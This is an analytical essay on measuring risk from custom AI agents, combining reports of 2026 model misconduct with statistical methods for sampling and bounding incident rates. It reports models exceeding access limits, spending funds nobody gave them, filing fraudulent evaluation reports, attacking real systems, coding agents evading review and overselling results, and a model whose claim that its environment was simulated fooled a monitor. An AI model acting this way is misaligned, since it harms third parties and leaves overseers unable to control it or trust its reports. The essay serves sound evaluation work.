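In September 2026, OpenAI began voluntarily publishing reports of misconduct by its own models. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced the system with six cases from the previous six months, and there were 19 cases by mid-October. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes several of them.

An internal model working on a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website after getting past its access controls. During testing, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. In October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings in an evaluation. These three cases fall under research, testing and evaluation. Another model, while looking up public data for a dashboard,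 also accessed and changed internal systems, and that case is harder to classify.

The hospital case is particularly relevant to custom agents because the task had nothing to do with hacking. OpenAI's agent reached a protected system while collecting statistics from the web, a task plenty of companies might give a custom agent. The model was an internal one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, so the case doesn't establish how a released model would behave. Anthropic, by contrast, considers the behaviour in its own incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and that seems a fair reading of those incidents.

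These reports reflect what one company found and chose to publish. They can show that misconduct is possible in a given setting, but 19 selected cases, with no count of the sessions they were drawn from, can't establish how often it occurs.

### Whether the model or the setting was responsible

Custom agents that use the same model might show similar misconduct if it came mainly from the model, but the risk may be small if it came mainly from the test conditions.

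The conditions clearly contributed. Before the Hugging Face incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation. Those tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board, according to OpenAI. Rearranging the concentration formula gives

(0.93 / 0.07) × (700 / 198) ≈ 47

so a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. This measures discussion instead of harm, but it shows how strongly trouble can concentrate on a particular type of task within one setting.

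Similarly, in a number of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding the intended scope. But AISI also saw the misconduct in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so faulty prompts don't fully explain it.

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model, but it now says that both Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 behaved recklessly. After the July statement, it reran the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Anthropic found that signs an attack was unauthorised made Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, and making it clearer that the systems were real had no meaningful effect on its actions.

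In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of AISI's evaluation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in models from other companies. AISI (2026) argues that such findings matter beyond evaluations because people increasingly use models for long, unsupervised tasks.

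These results suggest that both the model and the setting contributed, in proportions that vary by model. A clear statement of which systems a custom agent may touch could prevent much of this behaviour if the agent runs on Opus 4.7, but would be less reliable if it runs on Mythos 5.

Anthropic also tested its current safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The cyber classifiers that come with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. A custom agent built on Fable 5 gets the cyber classifiers automatically, but not the auto mode ones. The cyber classifiers lower the likely k for hacking by customers' agents, but they do little to prevent wrong refunds or deleted files, which they aren't designed to detect.

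### Misconduct in ordinary coding sessions

Incidents in evaluations would be weak evidence that risk concentrates in the untested tail if mainstream agents misbehaved just as often in everyday work. One study looked for such misbehavior in 8,600 real coding-agent sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and the researchers' own use.

The researchers defined two kinds of misconduct. An agent evades monitoring if it weakens a review or oversight process without the user's permission, for example by merging code into a project's main branch without authorisation. It oversells its work if its messages would give a reasonable user a materially better picture of the results than the evidence supports, for example by saying that all tests passed when it never ran them.

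Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against detailed written criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every case Claude had marked severe, and could overturn the judgement. The researchers refined the criteria on 100 randomly chosen sessions and checked severe cases by hand. They found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of the public sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. Between 1.9% and 3.7% of the public sessions contained at least one of these behaviours, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

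At those rates, the insurer's programmers would see about 19 severe cases of evasion and 18 of overselling in their 1,000 coding sessions each day. Because mainstream coding work also produces severe cases, an incident elsewhere does not prove that risk concentrates there.

A case counted as severe if it had significant consequences or if the misconduct was flagrant, so a severe case could do little harm. In one example, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned 16 blank answers. The agent invented the user's decisions, recorded them in a file for other agents to follow and presented them as the user's own. The researchers classed this as severe because it was so blatant, although the user soon objected and the file was easy to restore. The case would add little to a calculation of expected harm.

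The sessions may also be unrepresentative, since people who contribute their coding sessions to a public dataset could differ from programmers at a bank. An AI judge will also miss some misconduct and flag some acceptable behavior. The study was designed to measure how often misconduct happens in real use, not to compare mainstream harnesses with custom ones.

### Why dividing the two rates fails

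Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of AISI's runs, and severe evasion occurred in 1.9% of the public coding sessions. The ratio of these rates, about 11, is not an estimate of k, for several reasons.

The tasks were different, since AISI asked its agents to hack and ordinary programmers mostly don't ask theirs to. Anthropic says cybersecurity evaluations are unusually likely to produce this behaviour because they favour agents that are persistent and creative at getting around obstacles. To estimate the effect of the set-up alone, researchers would have to give the same tasks to a mainstream product and to custom agents.

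The evaluators had also removed safeguards that most customers can't remove, so part of the ratio is due to the missing safeguards rather than to custom harnesses. The two studies also counted incidents that differ in harm, such as an attack on a stranger's software project and a false claim that the tests passed. And an evaluation run can last many times longer than a coding session. If evaluation runs lasted ten hours and coding sessions lasted one, a ratio of 11 per run would be only about 1.1 per hour.

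The 21% figure, nine cases in 43 runs, is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent, but they were not, because one agent left material on a public website that later agents found and used.

Even similar evaluations give very different rates. Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, or about one in 23,500. AISI found misconduct in ten of 122 runs, or about one in 12, which is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate. Much of the difference probably comes from the denominators, since all of AISI's agents had internet access and many of Anthropic's may not have. Still, someone who wanted a high or low k could get it by choosing which evaluation to use.

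### Who searches for incidents

Published incidents depend on detection as well as on what agents do. If people detect a fraction *d* of incidents, and this fraction differs between the tail and mainstream deployments, the ratio that appears in public reports is

k × (tail d / mainstream d)

Suppose all incidents are equally severe, the true k is 10, and people detect half of the incidents in mainstream products but only 1% of those in custom agents. The published ratio would be 10 × 0.01 / 0.5, or 0.2, so custom agents would appear five times safer than mainstream products when they were ten times as dangerous.

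The 2026 reports suggest that detection can be poor even at organisations with good logs. Forlini reports that OpenAI did not learn of three of its four newly disclosed June incidents until August or September. Anthropic found its first three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own transcripts. The two affected organisations it could initially reach had noticed nothing.

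Laboratories can search like this because they keep detailed records of their own evaluations. Nobody has searched customers' custom agents in a comparable way, and some of those agents, such as the mailbox script, keep no log. People affected by the script might notice a missing email without connecting it to an AI agent.

AISI's statement that there is "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios" is only mildly reassuring, because people would probably have noticed a dramatic attack on a well-known company but not a custom agent that occasionally opened records it had no permission to use. AISI adds that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

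The reports also omit most of the harm that k is supposed to include. They cover misconduct by models, so they leave out cases where an agent refuses valid claims because it follows a badly written rule, or leaks records because someone set its permissions too wide. These failures may well be more common among custom agents than attempts to hack strangers.

### A k for each kind of agent

The 2026 evidence supports a high k for one small group of set-ups, those that gave very capable models hard hacking tasks with few protections. However, OpenAI has since blocked live internet access during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all evaluation traffic. Anthropic now asks partners that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate their test environments and watch runs in real time. If these measures work, k will fall for such set-ups, and estimates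 of their danger based on past incidents will be too high.

For ordinary custom agents, the incidents don't establish that k is above 1, but they don't rule out a k of 20 either. k is probably below 1 for the typical agent, because its work tends to be narrow and a person often makes the final decision. But the overall k is an average weighted by activity, so a few dangerous agents can account for most of it.

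Suppose 15% of activity is untested. Within that, 95% comes from narrow agents with a k of 0.2, and 5% from unattended agents with broad permissions and a k of 50. The overall value is

0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 50 ≈ 2.7

and the untested activity causes about 32% of all harm. Nearly all of that comes from the unattended agents, which carry 0.75% of total activity and cause 30% of total harm.

If only 1% of the untested activity came from unattended agents, the overall k would be about 0.7 and the untested share of harm would fall to 11%. The fourth premise would then be false, even though each unattended agent would be as dangerous as before. Whether the premise holds may therefore depend less on how the typical custom agent behaves than on how many agents have broad access and run unattended.

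## Finding and counting agents that are on no list

If a few unattended agents with broad access cause most of the harm in the tail, evaluators need to know roughly how many such agents exist. They would normally inspect a random sample of agents, but they have to draw it from a list, and the abandoned mailbox script is not on anyone's list of agents.

### Why a larger sample doesn't help

A sampling frame is the list from which statisticians draw a sample. An agent missing from the frame has no chance of selection, however large the sample is.

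Suppose a company has 1,000 equally active agents, but its inventory lists only 800. The listed agents have one harmful session per 1,000, and the other 200 have six. The true rate is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 per 1,000

An evaluator who samples 5,000 sessions from the listed agents would expect five to be harmful. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 0.3 to 2.3 per 1,000 sessions, which is wide enough to include the true rate. With a million sessions, the interval would narrow to about 0.94 to 1.06 and exclude the true rate.

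The error caused by the incomplete list is

missing share × (rate among missing agents − rate among listed agents)

or 0.2 × (6 − 1) = 1 per 1,000 here. Sample size does not appear in this formula. To correct the estimate, the evaluator has to learn how much activity is missing from the list and how dangerous it is.

### Who holds which list

A model provider can list the accounts that send it requests and the API keys they use, which are codes that identify the sender for billing. But if a team runs five agents with one key, the provider may be unable to tell them apart, because it learns little about the harness behind each request.

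An organisation usually has several partial lists of its agents, compiled for other purposes. The finance department keeps invoices from model providers, network staff keep records of connections, and IT staff know which accounts can log in to the mail and payment systems. The mailbox script could appear in all three, as a few cents on a monthly bill, a nightly connection to a model provider and a login to the mail server at 2 a.m., but nothing in these entries would identify it as an agent.

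Some of these traces may be missing. If the former employee paid for the key personally, the company has no invoice. If the script runs on a rented server outside the company's network, the company has no connection record either. But the script can't file or delete emails without logging in to the mail server.

Login records are probably the best place to start looking for agents that can do damage, since an agent has to get into a system before it can change anything there. They work less well when an agent uses an employee's password, because its activity then looks like the employee's. Investigators would then have to look for patterns such as a login at exactly the same second every night.

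### A tool that looks for seven products

Some companies use software to search for unapproved agents. Microsoft (2026) describes a preview of one such tool, Shadow AI, for administrators of its Microsoft 365 office software. For each agent it detects, an administrator can see how many devices and users have it and when they first and last used it.

As of August 2026, the tool could detect seven agents and AI applications: OpenClaw, ChatGPT Desktop, Ollama Desktop, Poe Desktop, Claw/ZeroClaw, OpenCode and Claude Desktop. It could block only OpenClaw. Customers needed a Microsoft E5 licence and Windows devices that ran Microsoft's Defender security software and were enrolled in Intune, its device-management service. To see how much data an agent sent or received, they also needed another Microsoft service.

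A result of zero would therefore mean only that the tool found none of the seven named products on the devices it covered. The mailbox script is not one of those products and may run on a server that nobody enrolled. The tool is useful for finding unapproved copies of well-known software, which can be dangerous too, but it isn't designed to find homemade agents.

A company could instead flag every program that contacts a model provider. That might find the mailbox script, along with many harmless chat windows and writing assistants. It would still miss agents that use a self-hosted model.

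### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

Even an organisation with detailed logs can have an incomplete list. Anthropic limited its July 2026 search to the 141,006 evaluation runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. By the next day it had found its first three incidents, the earliest from April.

In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed. Those runs also had internet access, and one contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic says it had used an AI agent for the original search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly.

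A review can miss a harmful transcript because the transcript was never in the set under review (a list error) or because the reviewer failed to recognise it (a search error). The January incident seems to have been a list error. Anthropic had chosen the transcripts by whether it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it was wrong about some runs, so reading the 141,006 transcripts more carefully would not have revealed the incident.

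Anthropic then widened the list to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. These transcripts included everything from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and the logs of sub-agents. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no other case of similar or worse severity.

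The wider list reduced the risk of a list error, but it was so large that Anthropic had to filter it, which increased the risk of search errors. After the filtering, Claude did not review 472 million transcripts, about 98% of the total. If, for example, a tool had uploaded a file to a real website and returned only the word "done", the transcript might have contained no address for the initial scan to detect.

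Finding all four known incidents again is encouraging, but four cases are a small test. A search that detects a fraction d of incidents has a d⁴ chance of finding all four, so even one that missed half would pass about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four cases beforehand and could design the search with them in mind. A harder test would be to hide a few hundred new transcripts of different kinds among the 481 million and count how many the search found.

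A reviewer can have the right transcript and still miss the problem. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which examines transcripts after a run has finished, on the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The wider search did find this incident, so the reasoning did not mislead it.

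OpenAI has reported that a misconfigured test also let its models reach the internet, and that Irregular, Anthropic's partner for its exercises, investigated. Irregular might therefore find further gaps by comparing its own records with each laboratory's list of affected runs.

### Estimating what two lists both miss

Anthropic found the missing set because it compiled its transcripts a second time for a different purpose. The overlap between two lists of the same population can also provide an estimate of how many members are on neither list. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture because they use it to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then catching a second sample.

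Suppose an insurer identifies 120 agents from its invoices and 80 from its network records, and 40 agents are on both lists. The invoices cover half of the 80 agents in the network records. If they also cover half of all the insurer's agents, the total is

120 × 80 / 40 = 240

The two lists together contain 120 + 80 − 40 = 160 different agents, so if the estimated total is 240, 80 are on neither. Chance alone makes that total uncertain by about 40 in either direction.

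To count the overlap, someone has to recognise the same agent on both lists. This can be difficult if an invoice shows a key called `ops-test-2` and the network record shows only a computer's address. If the insurer's staff overlook ten of the 40 matches, the estimated total rises to 320 and the estimated number on neither list rises from 80 to 150.

The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't make an agent more or less likely to be on the other. But official projects tend to appear in every record, while employees' private scripts appear in few. The table splits the same 120, 80 and 40 agents into these two groups and applies the formula to each.

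| Agents | On invoices | In network records | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official projects | 60 | 54 | 36 | 90 |
| Employees' scripts | 60 | 26 | 4 | 390 |
| Calculated together | 120 | 80 | 40 | 240 |

The separate estimates add up to 480, twice the combined estimate, and imply that 320 agents are on neither list. Splitting the agents this way corrects the bias if the assumption holds within each group. But the estimate for scripts depends on only four matches. It would be 520 with three matches and 312 with five.

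Lists can also overlap too little. If the network records cover only office computers and most of the agents on the invoices run in the cloud, the two lists might share just ten agents. The formula would then give 960 agents, perhaps several times the true number.

The worst failure occurs when a whole kind of agent is missing from both lists, as self-hosted agents would be. If the insurer had 300 of them besides the 240, the lists would still contain 120 and 80 agents, with 40 in common. The estimate would still be 240 when the true total was 540, and nothing in the lists would reveal the mistake.

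A third list helps only if it can include agents that the others can't. The insurer could start from a list of its teams, which is probably complete because payroll depends on it. Suppose it has 200 teams, picks ten at random and examines every scheduled program and login belonging to them. If the search finds five agents that are on neither of the original lists, the estimate for the whole company is

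5 × 200 / 10 = 100

unlisted agents. With only five found, the plausible range runs from about 30 to 230, and it would be wider if such agents are concentrated in a few teams. Even this search could miss the mailbox script, because its owner has left and no current team may be responsible for it.

### Estimating unseen activity from one log

A model provider often has only one log. It can still use the Good-Turing method to estimate how much activity comes from harnesses that have not appeared in a sample.

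Suppose a provider picks 10,000 sessions at random from its log and finds 400 harnesses that appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the unseen share is

400 / 10,000 = 4%

Exactly 400 of the 10,000 sessions in the sample use a harness that appears in none of the other 9,999. A session picked at random from the sample therefore has a 4% chance of using a harness not seen in the rest, and the next session drawn from the log has about the same chance of using a new one. With a sample this large, the sampling error is only about half a percentage point either way.

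The 4% is a share of activity, so it is little help in estimating the number of harnesses. It could come from 40,000 harnesses that each account for one session in a million, or from four million that each account for one in 100 million. In both cases, about 400 harnesses would appear once in the sample. A provider that can count only tool calls could use the same method to estimate a share of calls.

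The estimate applies only to the log. If the log covers 80% of all agent activity and the rest comes from self-hosted agents with other harnesses, the unseen share of all activity is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.04 ≈ 23%

Even within the log, the sessions have to be a random sample. If the provider takes them all from the second week of the month, an agent that runs only at month-end can't appear, and the formula doesn't account for this.

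The method also depends on telling harnesses apart. If the provider counts every release of a product as a separate harness, the estimate will be too high. For example, 300 of the 400 might be versions of products that appear elsewhere in the sample, and correcting for this would lower the estimate to 1%. The opposite mistake is more worrying. Hundreds of homemade scripts might use the provider's standard software library and look identical in the log, so the provider would count them as one common harness and the estimate would be too low.

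Privacy rules can ruin the calculation. A provider may drop small groups before anyone examines the results, as Anthropic did in its study of API traffic. If the provider removes every harness that appears only once, the formula gives an unseen share of 0%, however long the tail is. The provider should therefore count these harnesses before it applies the privacy filter, and it can publish the total without describing any of them.

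### What outside evaluators can inspect

Outside evaluators usually depend on companies for lists of agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR let any company withdraw silently before the company approved the release of its information. This may have helped persuade companies to take part, but readers of such a report can't know whether a company with worse results dropped out.

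Some evaluators gained much closer access in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto the team's conclusions.

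METR also has an agreement to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred, and Anthropic lets its employees share confidential information. These terms are especially useful for finding errors in the list of incidents, because with only the transcripts of the known incidents, METR could check how Anthropic had interpreted them but could not look for a fifth.

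OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's description of their tasks, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, so it has a good chance of finding search errors, but the sampling frame for this phase is a single training run.

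Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December, to examine a few models, selected alignment evaluations and many old transcripts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes this as "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI decides whether Transluce can see more, and the agreement prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce plans to report which requests OpenAI declined, so readers will learn about some of the gaps in its sample.

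Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the project most relevant to internal agents, in which a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. Among other questions, the team will study whether models try to undermine their developers' control during internal deployment. Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that risk also depends on whether a company's monitors cover all of its deployments.

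Talking to employees could help evaluators find unlisted deployments, since someone may remember a script that a former colleague left running. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to OpenAI's staff and that none can read its internal Slack messages. If an employee who hasn't been approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

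None of these arrangements seems to give evaluators a random sample of customers' agents. OpenAI's initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) cites the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI. That knowledge could help evaluators design realistic tests, but the work described there concerns Anthropic's models and safeguards, not an inventory of customers' agents.

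### Objections to wider access

Customers' transcripts can contain medical records, legal advice and trade secrets. A patient who gives a hospital information for treatment hasn't agreed to let a safety researcher read it, and the hospital may have chosen its model provider partly for the provider's privacy promises. This is a strong objection to giving evaluators unrestricted access to customers' data, but it applies much less to a laboratory's tests on fictional companies.

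Laboratories also want to protect their own information. Anthropic argues that some details of its safety work could help malicious actors and that others, such as those about computing resources and training, are commercially sensitive. Its alternative to publishing them is to share them with evaluators under confidentiality rules.

The public can check less of the resulting work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions affected important evidence, but readers have to trust METR's reading of that evidence.

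Attackers can target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and probed its systems in May, but failed to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both events as near misses and increased its security spending. A list of forgotten agents with broad permissions would be particularly attractive to an attacker because it would show which systems nobody watches.

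Counting agents requires much less information than inspecting them, so these objections are weaker against counting. A provider could publish the two numbers in a Good-Turing estimate, the 400 and the 10,000, without naming any customers. For capture-recapture, an evaluator could compare the two lists on the insurer's computers and take away only the totals of 120, 80 and 40.

Finding out what the unlisted agents do requires reading their records. The insurer is often best placed to do this, since it already holds its customers' data and can switch off a dangerous agent the same day. An outside evaluator could choose which agents the insurer examines, so that the insurer can't pick only the ones it expects to pass.

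## Choosing which agents to test and what a clean result shows

Even an evaluator who has a complete list of agents can't test all of them. An evaluator who can run, say, 10,000 test sessions has to decide how many to use on the few products that account for most activity and how many on everything else.

### Dividing 10,000 tests

Statisticians usually start by sorting a population into strata, groups whose members they expect to be alike. Suppose an evaluator sorts agents into mainstream products, custom agents that a team maintains, and unattended scripts, and that these groups have the shares of activity and incident rates in the table below.

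To estimate the overall incident rate as precisely as possible, the evaluator should test each stratum in proportion to its share of activity multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes this classical rule, called Neyman allocation, and applies it to testing AI on a limited budget. A session either has an incident or doesn't, so a stratum with incident rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). For mainstream products, the product of the two numbers is

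0.9 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0284

and for unattended scripts it is

0.01 × √(0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 0.0014

| Stratum | Share of activity | Incident rate | Tests to estimate the overall rate | Tests to estimate total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream products | 90% | 0.1% | 78.6% | 45% |
| Maintained custom agents | 9% | 0.5% | 17.5% | 10% |
| Unattended scripts | 1% | 2% | 3.9% | 45% |

The last column assumes that an incident in an unattended script does 20 times as much harm as one elsewhere. To estimate total harm, an evaluator then multiplies the scripts' 0.0014 by 20, which makes it almost equal to the figure for mainstream products. The scripts' share of the tests rises from 387 sessions to about 4,460.

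If the evaluator ignored the formula and allocated tests in proportion to activity (9,000, 900 and 100), the standard error of the estimated overall rate would rise only from 0.36 to 0.39 incidents per 1,000 sessions, around a true rate of 1.55. But this allocation would estimate harm poorly, because the scripts cause three-quarters of it and 100 script sessions have a 13% chance of including no incident. The evaluator would need about 20 times as many tests to match the precision of the last column.

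Someone who needs both estimates should lean towards the division for harm, because it makes the standard error of the overall rate only about 30% larger. The division for the overall rate makes the standard error of the harm estimate 2.3 times as large.

Either way, the evaluator has to weight the results by each stratum's share of activity. The 10,000 tests in the last column would produce about 99 incidents, nearly all in scripts. Without weighting, that gives an incident rate of about 1%, more than six times the true rate.

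To use the formula, the evaluator needs the incident rates that the tests are meant to find. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, suggests a small pilot round to estimate the spread in each stratum before dividing the remaining budget. This can fail when incidents are rare. A pilot of 100 sessions per stratum would find no incidents in mainstream products 90% of the time. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would assign those products no further tests. Evaluators can avoid this by adding half an incident to every pilot count or by setting a minimum number of tests for each stratum.

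### What 3,000 clean sessions show

If an agent has an incident rate of p and its sessions are independent, the chance that n sessions are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

So 3,000 clean sessions give an upper bound of about 0.1%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact requirements as 29 clean trials to bound the rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Researchers also use the rule to plan tests. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate networks, uses it to calculate that claiming a damage rate below 1% takes a few hundred runs in each condition.

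A bound of 0.1% still allows up to 1,000 incidents a year in a product with a million annual sessions. The bound also assumes that the evaluator's monitor detects every incident. If the monitor detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

Bounding the incident rate in every stratum takes far more tests than estimating the overall rate, because each stratum needs the same number of tests however small its share of activity. Suppose a regulator wants assurance that none of 20 kinds of agent has an incident rate above 1%. Giving each kind its own 95% bound takes 20 × 299 = 5,980 clean sessions. But each bound can be wrong 5% of the time, so at least one of the 20 could easily be wrong. To be 95% confident in all 20 together, the evaluator would need about 600 clean sessions from each kind, or 12,000 in total, which is more than the whole budget.

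What a clean result shows also depends on what counts as one trial. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) found no false positives among 20 components, which puts an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-positive rate. Dividing the same components by operating condition gives 54 units and lowers the bound to 5.4%, though the test itself is no better. The paper treats the lower figure as merely descriptive, and adds that neither result is a guarantee for kinds of component that the test left out.

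### Many sessions from a few harnesses

The 3/n rule assumes independent sessions, but sessions in the same harness share its instructions, tools and faults. Suppose the 3,000 clean sessions consist of 100 from each of 30 custom harnesses. Statisticians measure how alike the sessions within a harness are with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if they are no more alike than sessions from different harnesses and 1 if they all have the same outcome. With m sessions from each harness, n sessions are worth about

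n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, that is

3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 275

and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

| Correlation within a harness | Independent sessions it is worth | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.03 | 756 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 0.48 | 62 | 4.7% |

The 0.03 comes from the earlier example in which 48 of 998 rarely used set-ups had an incident rate 50 times higher than the others. The 0.48 is the correlation that *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office-work agents in simulated workspaces, measured between repeated trials of the same task. Sessions in one custom harness would normally involve different tasks and so should be less alike, but the 0.48 is a reason not to assume that their correlation is negligible.

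Running more sessions in the same 30 harnesses would barely help. With a correlation of 0.1, even a million sessions would give only as much information as 300 independent ones. Running ten sessions in each of 300 harnesses would take the same number of sessions as the original test but give as much information as about 1,580 independent ones.

New harnesses are expensive to set up, however. If preparing one costs as much as running C sessions, the most efficient number of sessions per harness is about

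√(C × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

With C = 100 and a correlation of 0.1, that is 30. The original test, including the preparation, would cost the same as 6,000 sessions. For the same money, the evaluator could run 30 sessions in each of 46 harnesses, which would provide about as much information as 354 independent sessions.

Developers' published zero results often have the same problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined claims of zero or near-zero results in several companies' reports. OpenAI counted repeated attempts at a single task, and Anthropic counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each. Neither count should be used as n in the 3/n formula, which assumes independent trials. When a company reports 0% without a denominator, nobody can calculate a bound.

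### Nine set-ups in place of 81

Sampling works for set-ups that already exist. An evaluator may also want to know which combinations of features are dangerous, including ones that no company has built yet. With three models, three harnesses, three levels of access and three approval rules, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible set-ups. Software engineers often deal with this by pairwise testing, in which every option of one feature appears at least once with every option of each other feature. Nine set-ups are enough:

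| Test | Model | Harness | Access | Approval needed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Supported product | Read only | Every action |
| 2 | A | Framework | Edit | Risky actions |
| 3 | A | Homemade | Administrator | Nothing |
| 4 | B | Supported product | Edit | Nothing |
| 5 | B | Framework | Administrator | Every action |
| 6 | B | Homemade | Read only | Risky actions |
| 7 | C | Supported product | Administrator | Risky actions |
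| 8 | C | Framework | Read only | Nothing |
| 9 | C | Homemade | Edit | Every action |

There are 54 possible pairs of options. Each set-up contains six, and the nine set-ups together cover each pair exactly once. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) calls such a table a covering array and describes it as the most common kind of test suite in this field.

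The method rests on evidence about how ordinary software fails. NIST, the US standards institute, says in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that one or two factors cause most software failures, and that all or nearly all failures involve no more than six. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite studies in which pairwise testing could have identified 50% to 97% of faults. They also describe a medical device fault that appeared only when four conditions held at once, including that exactly 31 days had passed. The nine set-ups above would have a one-in-nine chance of including any particular combination of four options.

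Agents may break the assumption that faults involve only a few factors. Gringras's map-reduce harness made Claude Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so, and its effects differed again on other benchmarks, so the harness's effect depended on both the model and the task. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports the same pattern for ability. Across 66 combinations of model and harness, the best harness for a given model depended on the kind of task, though the study ran each task only once and did not fully match the settings, so some of that may be noise. The nine set-ups include only a third of all possible triples, and covering every triple would take at least 27 set-ups.

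Interactions between two factors also seem to be routine in agents, whereas in ordinary software they mostly appear as occasional bugs. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses on programming tasks, and changing the harness reversed the ranking of two models in six of nine comparisons. Pairwise testing would include each of those model-harness pairs, but an evaluator who saw test 3 fail would need further tests to tell which of its six pairs was responsible.

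A conventional program with a faulty combination of settings usually fails every time, so one run is enough, but an agent might fail in only one session out of 200. To put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate in each of the nine set-ups, the evaluator would need nearly 2,700 clean sessions in total. Standing instructions are also harder to cover than choices with three options, because they are free text and small changes in their wording can matter.

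Pairwise testing therefore seems best as a quick first search for dangerous combinations. It can't measure the incident rate, because it gives a set-up that hardly anybody uses the same weight as one that accounts for half of all activity.

### Testing a private agent where it runs

Many of the agents an evaluator wants to test belong to companies that don't publish them. The evaluator could visit an insurer, for example, and test its actual claims agent with the real instructions, private tools and permissions. No other method reproduces the set-up as faithfully.

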